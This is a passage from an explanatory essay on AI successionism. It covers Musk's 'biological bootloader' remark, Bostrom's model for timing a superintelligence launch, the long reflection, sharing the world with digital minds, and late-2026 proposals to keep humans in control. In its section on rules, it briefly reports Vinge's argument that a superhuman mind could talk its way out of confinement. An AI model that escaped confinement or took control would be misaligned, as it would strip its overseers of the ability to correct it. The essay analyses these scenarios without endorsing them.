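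Musk then drew far more attention to the subject on 5 October, when he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* traces his earlier uses of the phrase. In 2014 he hoped that we were *not* just the bootloader for digital superintelligence, but added that it was "unfortunately" becoming more probable that we were. In 2025 he wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be one, without saying whether he minded.

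Readers disagreed about what Musk now meant. Torres quotes Gary Marcus, who concluded that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines", and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who thought Musk's true aim was finally clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI understood Musk to be describing a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) gave a milder reading, in which Musk had recast an old warning and was still concerned about safety.

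The post does not say that people should die. A bootloader stops running after it has done its job, but Arena Magazine notes that the computer does not necessarily delete it. The magazine also compares bootloaders to immigrants who came to America for the sake of those who would follow. By 2026, Musk regarded an outcome he had hoped to avoid in 2014 as a kind of success.

Musk described the outcome more fully in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, released on 20 October. According to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he expects humans to have no hope of final control over superintelligence, which would treat us much as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule. Chimpanzees live in reserves largely because people have taken so much of their forest. Musk would make AI care about truth and be curious about the universe,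 so that it found human civilisation too interesting to destroy. Humans would survive, so this would not be replacement in the full sense, but they would no longer direct events or be the main subject of history, and their welfare would matter only as far as it kept them interesting.

Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label hides much wider support for replacing humanity, because it covers people who want independent machines to displace us but not those who want to become posthuman themselves, for instance by uploading their minds. Torres separates a "coexistence view", in which posthumans would live beside ordinary people, from a "replacement view", in which they would take our place. Torres thinks coexistence is completely implausible, since posthumans would find us useless and would want our resources.

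The distinction matches the difference between dying out with heirs and changing into something else. It also helps explain a 2025 exchange in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated before saying yes and then, as Wright reports, talked about people transforming their minds and bodies. Someone who hopes for such a change may want humanity to continue and the present species to end.

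But Torres goes too far in treating people who want posthumans as supporters of extinction. Torres's examples include Dario Amodei, who has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Believing that a plan will lead to someone's death is a good reason to oppose it, but it isn't evidence that the plan's supporters want that death. The prediction that posthumans would lead to our extinction is also uncertain, because people on Earth would use such a small part of the resources available in space.

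But merging with machines might not keep people in charge. Alexander notes that for about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone. Today the human adds nothing. If the same happens in other fields, people who merge with AI will still be behind it, though slightly less far than people who don't.

Nobody knows how many AI developers hold such views. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* summarises reporting in which Sun, a journalist, describes a smaller group as "successionist-lite", meaning that they are indifferent to AIs running things or even prefer it. Others are only resigned to it, like the laboratory employee Teslo met who thought AI rule would at least be much better than everyone dying. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) suggests that people building a technology that might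 kill everyone feel a painful tension, which they can relieve by believing that our replacements would be better than we are. This may explain why some people find successionism attractive, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

Most public arguments about AI and extinction are about facts rather than values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI to analyse 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that speakers differed mainly over what will happen and what would cause it. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether anyone could keep control of superintelligence, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable, a premise that successionists reject. Across all the podcast's topics, speakers left about two-fifths of their value judgements and definitions unstated,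 so some may disagree about what would count as extinction without noticing.

The wider public's view is hard to establish. Samuel writes that most people are definitely not okay with replacement, which is very likely true, but cites no poll. Polls about whether AI is dangerous do not measure attitudes to replacement, because a person can fear being killed by machines and still be glad to have conscious heirs.

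In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked participants to compare a world without a catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe killed 80 percent of people, and one in which it killed everybody. Fewer than a quarter thought that going from 80 percent to everybody was a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to 80 percent. The share rose to about three-quarters when the researchers asked participants to assume that survivors would go on to a very long and much better future. People's judgements therefore depended heavily on what they expected extinction to prevent. The researchers did not ask whether that future would have to belong to humans.

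## What could be decided before the transition

People who agree that machines should not displace humanity can still disagree about what to do beforehand. Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity, but he noted that "we are the initiators" and could make some outcomes more likely than others. He compared it to an avalanche, which something small can start, and said it might be hard to tell which push was the right one. People could refuse or delay superintelligence, settle their values first, share the world with digital minds, or make rules that keep humans in charge.

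### Refusal and delay

The most direct way to keep history human-centred is to avoid building minds greater than our own. While a ban on building them held, humans would remain history's authors, subject, interpreters and measure to the extent they are now. Vinge expected any ban to fail because whoever broke it would gain so much.

His argument, which is strongest when superintelligence looks like a prize, is weaker if governments doubt that anyone could control it. Suppose a government values a secret project at plus 10 if it goes well and minus 100 if the AI escapes control. If the chance of escape is above about 9 percent, the project has negative expected value, even if no inspector would ever find it. But a government that expects its rivals to cheat faces the danger whether or not it cheats too, and may decide to race. A treaty therefore has to give each side evidence that the others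 are keeping it.

Arms treaties have a mixed record of compliance. The 1972 convention on biological weapons included no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a huge secret weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles stationed inspectors outside missile factories, and by 1991 the two superpowers had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

Training the largest AI models takes enormous data centres, which are easier to find than a germ laboratory. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a limited time while inspectors checked that their biggest centres were idle. Research into better algorithms is much harder to inspect, and if it continued during a pause, ordinary computers might eventually be enough to run a dangerous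 system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares therefore want a global ban that also covers this research. Enforcing the ban would mean watching what researchers write and discuss, possibly for generations.

Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. A pause that came too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. A short pause could turn into a permanent ban. Its enforcers could become a global police state, and other humans would then have taken away most people's part in directing history.

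He is more favourable to a leading developer pausing to use some of its lead for precautions. Such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, but current leads are only a few months. Anthropic recently took a small step of this kind. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

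### How long should people alive today wait?

In his paper, Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people who already exist. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

In the simplest version of his model, the choice is between launching now and never launching. People have 40 years left on average. If a launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as the risk of disaster is below about 97 percent. The limit is that high mainly because success adds so many years. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

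People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. Let p₀ be the risk of disaster today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. If the launch comes after t years, a person can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The expected years of life are the years lived during the wait, plus the years that would follow a successful launch multiplied by the chance of surviving the wait and the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work saves more people than ordinary causes kill. It stops being worthwhile when the risk of a failed launch has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after launch and r is the proportional rate at which safety work reduces the risk.

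Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. In the first year of waiting, the risk falls by 5 percentage points while about 2.5 percent of people die. The two effects balance after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

| Launch | People who die before it | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | None | 50% | 700 |
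| After 9.4 years | 21% | 19% | 910 |
| After 40 years | 63% | 0.7% | 537 |
| Never | Everyone | None | 40 |

The best launch date depends on the assumptions. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best wait in this example is 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a plan he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would require developers to stop when they have the most to gain from continuing.

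The averages don't show where people's interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. The model also assumes that people keep dying at today's rate until the launch. Bostrom grants that waiting 50 years might make sense if effective anti-ageing treatments were clearly on the way.

The largest omission is future generations. Even with the best date in the example, there is a 19 percent chance that there will be no later generations. Someone who cares mainly about them would much prefer the forty-year wait, although most people alive today would be dead by then. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* defended far longer delays on such grounds. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* begins with a warning that other important factors would have to be considered before choosing a date. In the discussion below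 *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's adds that, all things considered, he would not endorse a concern only for existing people.

The model also largely leaves out who would direct events. If machines kept people healthy for 1,400 years and made every decision for them, the launch would count as a success under the model. A critic could lower the value of each year in such a world, but even at one-tenth the value, 1,400 years would be worth 140 present-day years, which is still more than 40.

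Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, old enough that an early launch might help him, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom denies that his analysis by itself supports any particular policy. But a reader who remembers only the 97 percent figure will take the paper as a case for speed, even though the figure comes from a choice between launching now and never launching, which nobody faces.

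### Reflection first

Some philosophers would use the time gained by a delay to decide what kind of future to aim for. MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and people debate what the best society would be. Humanity would take irreversible steps, such as settling the galaxy under a particular set of values, only after this period.

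A long reflection would protect humans' role as authors and interpreters of history, because they would choose its direction and have time to understand the choice. It would not guarantee that history stayed about humans or served only their good. After a few centuries of argument, people might conclude that other minds should inherit most of the universe.

The main difficulty is enforcement. Suppose that eighty years into the reflection, one country decides not to wait any longer and starts building ships to claim other stars. If the other countries don't stop it, it may settle the question for everyone. To stop it, they would need more power than any world body has ever had, and they would have to keep that power for as long as the debate lasted. Whoever held it could also decide which arguments people heard, and so could cause the premature lock-in that the reflection was meant to prevent.

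MacAskill now prefers a broader aim than the long reflection. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as a stage from which a society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. MacAskill compares people who aim for viatopia to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before they know where they are going.

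MacAskill contrasts this with two older approaches. Utopians decide what a perfect society looks like and aim for it, and later generations usually find the result appalling. Popper instead recommended "piecemeal engineering", solving the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks that is not enough for a transition to superintelligence, because many huge problems would arrive together and people would need a way to choose between them.

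His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures open and letting better arguments win over time. *Why viatopia is important* quotes an earlier description that also includes many moral views flourishing side by side.

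People with very different hopes could agree on most of this list, but it does not yet set priorities. MacAskill asks whether people should speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Wealth and safety are both on the list, so people must decide how much each matters before they can use it to answer him. Two other items also conflict, because he wants to keep options open and to set up arrangements that nobody can easily overturn, but a constitution that no later majority can change closes off options.

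One practical advantage of viatopia over a long reflection is that it need not stop everything at once. Governments could postpone only the choices that are hardest to reverse. For example, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as national territory. Extending that ban to companies and machines would let research continue, though somebody would still have to enforce it once claims became valuable.

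### Sharing the world with digital minds

Refusal and reflection are both ways of trying to delay the arrival of powerful new minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask how people could live with such minds. They assume that some digital minds could be conscious and have interests that matter as much as ours. Such minds might also be "super-beneficiaries", able to get far more well-being than a person from the same resources. They might need fewer resources to live, think thousands of times faster or feel more intense pleasure than any human brain allows.

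Fast copying causes trouble even for ordinary principles of fairness. Suppose an island has ten million people, all adults. It gives every adult mind one vote and divides a fund of 100 billion a year equally. It then grants full citizenship to 1,000 digital minds, whose number doubles every month.

| Months later | Digital minds | Their share of the vote | Yearly payment to each citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
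| 0 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 9,999 |
| 12 | 4.1 million | 29% | 7,094 |
| 14 | 16.4 million | 62% | 3,790 |
| 24 | 16.8 billion | 99.9% | 6 |

After fourteen months the digital minds can outvote the humans on everything, including who owns the island, even though nobody has cheated or seized power. After two years the payment is worthless to a person, though it might still keep a very cheap digital mind running. Paying according to need would not help the humans, because money that supports one person for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

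Shulman and Bostrom test remedies by asking whether we would accept them for humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many they made. Parents might have to deposit enough money to raise each child, or apply for a permit. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, the copies might have to share one vote. If that rule applied on the island from the start, the digital minds would have 1,000 votes between them.

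Limits on copying are easier to defend than a simple preference for humans, which Shulman and Bostrom warn could resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. But a rule that makes copies share one vote becomes harder to justify as the copies diverge. Two copies that have lived apart for thirty years, with different friends and opinions, are as distinct as twins, who each get their own vote. A permit system avoids this problem by limiting how many minds exist and letting each one vote.

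*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse two ways in which digital minds could outweigh us. A super-beneficiary is an individual who gains more from resources than any human could, whereas fast copying produces many individuals, who may each gain no more than we do. The difference affects the remedy, because permits would solve the problem of numbers but not that of a single mind with a stronger claim to the island's money than all the islanders together.

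In the most hopeful part of their paper, Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide a very large total of resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the third option is almost as good as the second. For humans, it may be more than 90 percent as good as having everything, because they would be so rich. If the solar system offers about a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth, 0.01 percent of it is still 100,000 times the energy of that sunlight.

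People could reserve places or decisions as well as resources. They might keep the Earth for themselves, or require a human vote on anything that affects it. Human good would then remain one standard for judging history, and humans would direct their own affairs, but most events would happen elsewhere and concern other minds.

Any such share is safe only while the stronger side is willing to respect it. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux by treaty. Prospectors found gold there six years later, and by 1877 the government had taken the land. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation, but the Sioux have refused the money and still want the land back.

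Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement and will design their successors to want the same. One worry is that their consent would mean little if people had engineered it. Habermas objected on similar grounds to parents designing their children. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a child has a natural starting point that parents can leave unchanged, while programmers must give a digital mind some preferences. They also hope that such minds could respect human rights without inner conflict.

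Designers have to give new minds some preferences, but not every choice is acceptable. It would be wrong to make minds content with servitude, even if none of them ever complained. A preference for honouring a small human share while they pursue their own lives is much easier to defend, and resembles bringing up children to pay for other people's pensions. It would be harder to make that preference reliable, since people would have to know that it would survive many generations of redesign.

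### Keeping humans in charge by rule

Rules could instead let AI advance while keeping people in control. Vinge doubted that this could work. He argued that a superhuman mind could talk its way out of confinement. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have the equivalent of about 19,000 years to plan for every week that passed for them. He also expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would prefer a machine without them. This second objection applies to a company acting alone, but is much weaker if the same rules bind every competitor.

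In late 2026 company leaders and politicians made several proposals of this kind.

| Proposal | What it would do | Legal standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shared limits | Limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people | A company proposal that binds nobody |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Make the company wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | A company policy |
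| The British "Manchester Compact" | Commit governments to four safeguards | A call for an agreement that does not yet exist |
| The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | A bill before Congress |

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, through OpenAI on 30 November. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted to limit superintelligence to preserve people's freedom and control. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. In a statement quoted by Landymore, Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew and as people became more capable.

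In the podcast released on 6 December, he added limits on recursive self-improvement, because he was not very confident that developers could start it at full scale without something going wrong for people. Stanciuc describes these limits as an agreement among AI laboratories, while Sanders, writing in Newsweek, describes them as imposed by governments. An agreement among laboratories might be quicker, but its members could leave it, and a company that never joined would gain from the others' restraint.

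A limit on AI set relative to human ability also needs a way to compare the two. AI already exceeds nearly everyone in some parts of mathematics but still needs human direction elsewhere, so a single score would hide the abilities that matter most. Regulators could set separate limits for particular abilities, such as breaking into computers or designing new AI without help.

A speed limit is simpler to check. Dario Amodei called for one in an essay that also announced Anthropic's 14-day wait, published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. Two more weeks make little difference if each generation of AI takes six months to build, but they would halve the speed if a generation took two weeks. However fast the machines worked, the wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, though each could still be a large advance.

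Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out the four safeguards he wants countries to agree on:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
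- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first safeguard would help people keep directing history, the next two would help them understand events, and the last concerns human good. None of them would keep history mostly about humans. Burnham's "always" is stricter than Altman's limits, which are meant to rise.

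Burnham plans to seek the compact in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The G20 cannot make binding law, so its members would have to pass their own laws. Much of the legislation he promised deals with cyberattacks rather than limits on AI.

Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In the transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he quotes its finding that companies now use AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". The institute called it highly uncertain how far this would go. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute also found no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems. This is a serious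 problem for the first safeguard, because governments would be promising control that nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

The American bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The headline reflects the difficulty of listing traits that cover dangerous systems without also covering systems that millions of people already use.

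The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Casar has said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement is a priority for the next Congress. Such a law would cover many of the leading developers, most of which are American, but it could not stop a laboratory in China from carrying on. China would need similar rules, and each country would need a way to check that the other was enforcing its rules.
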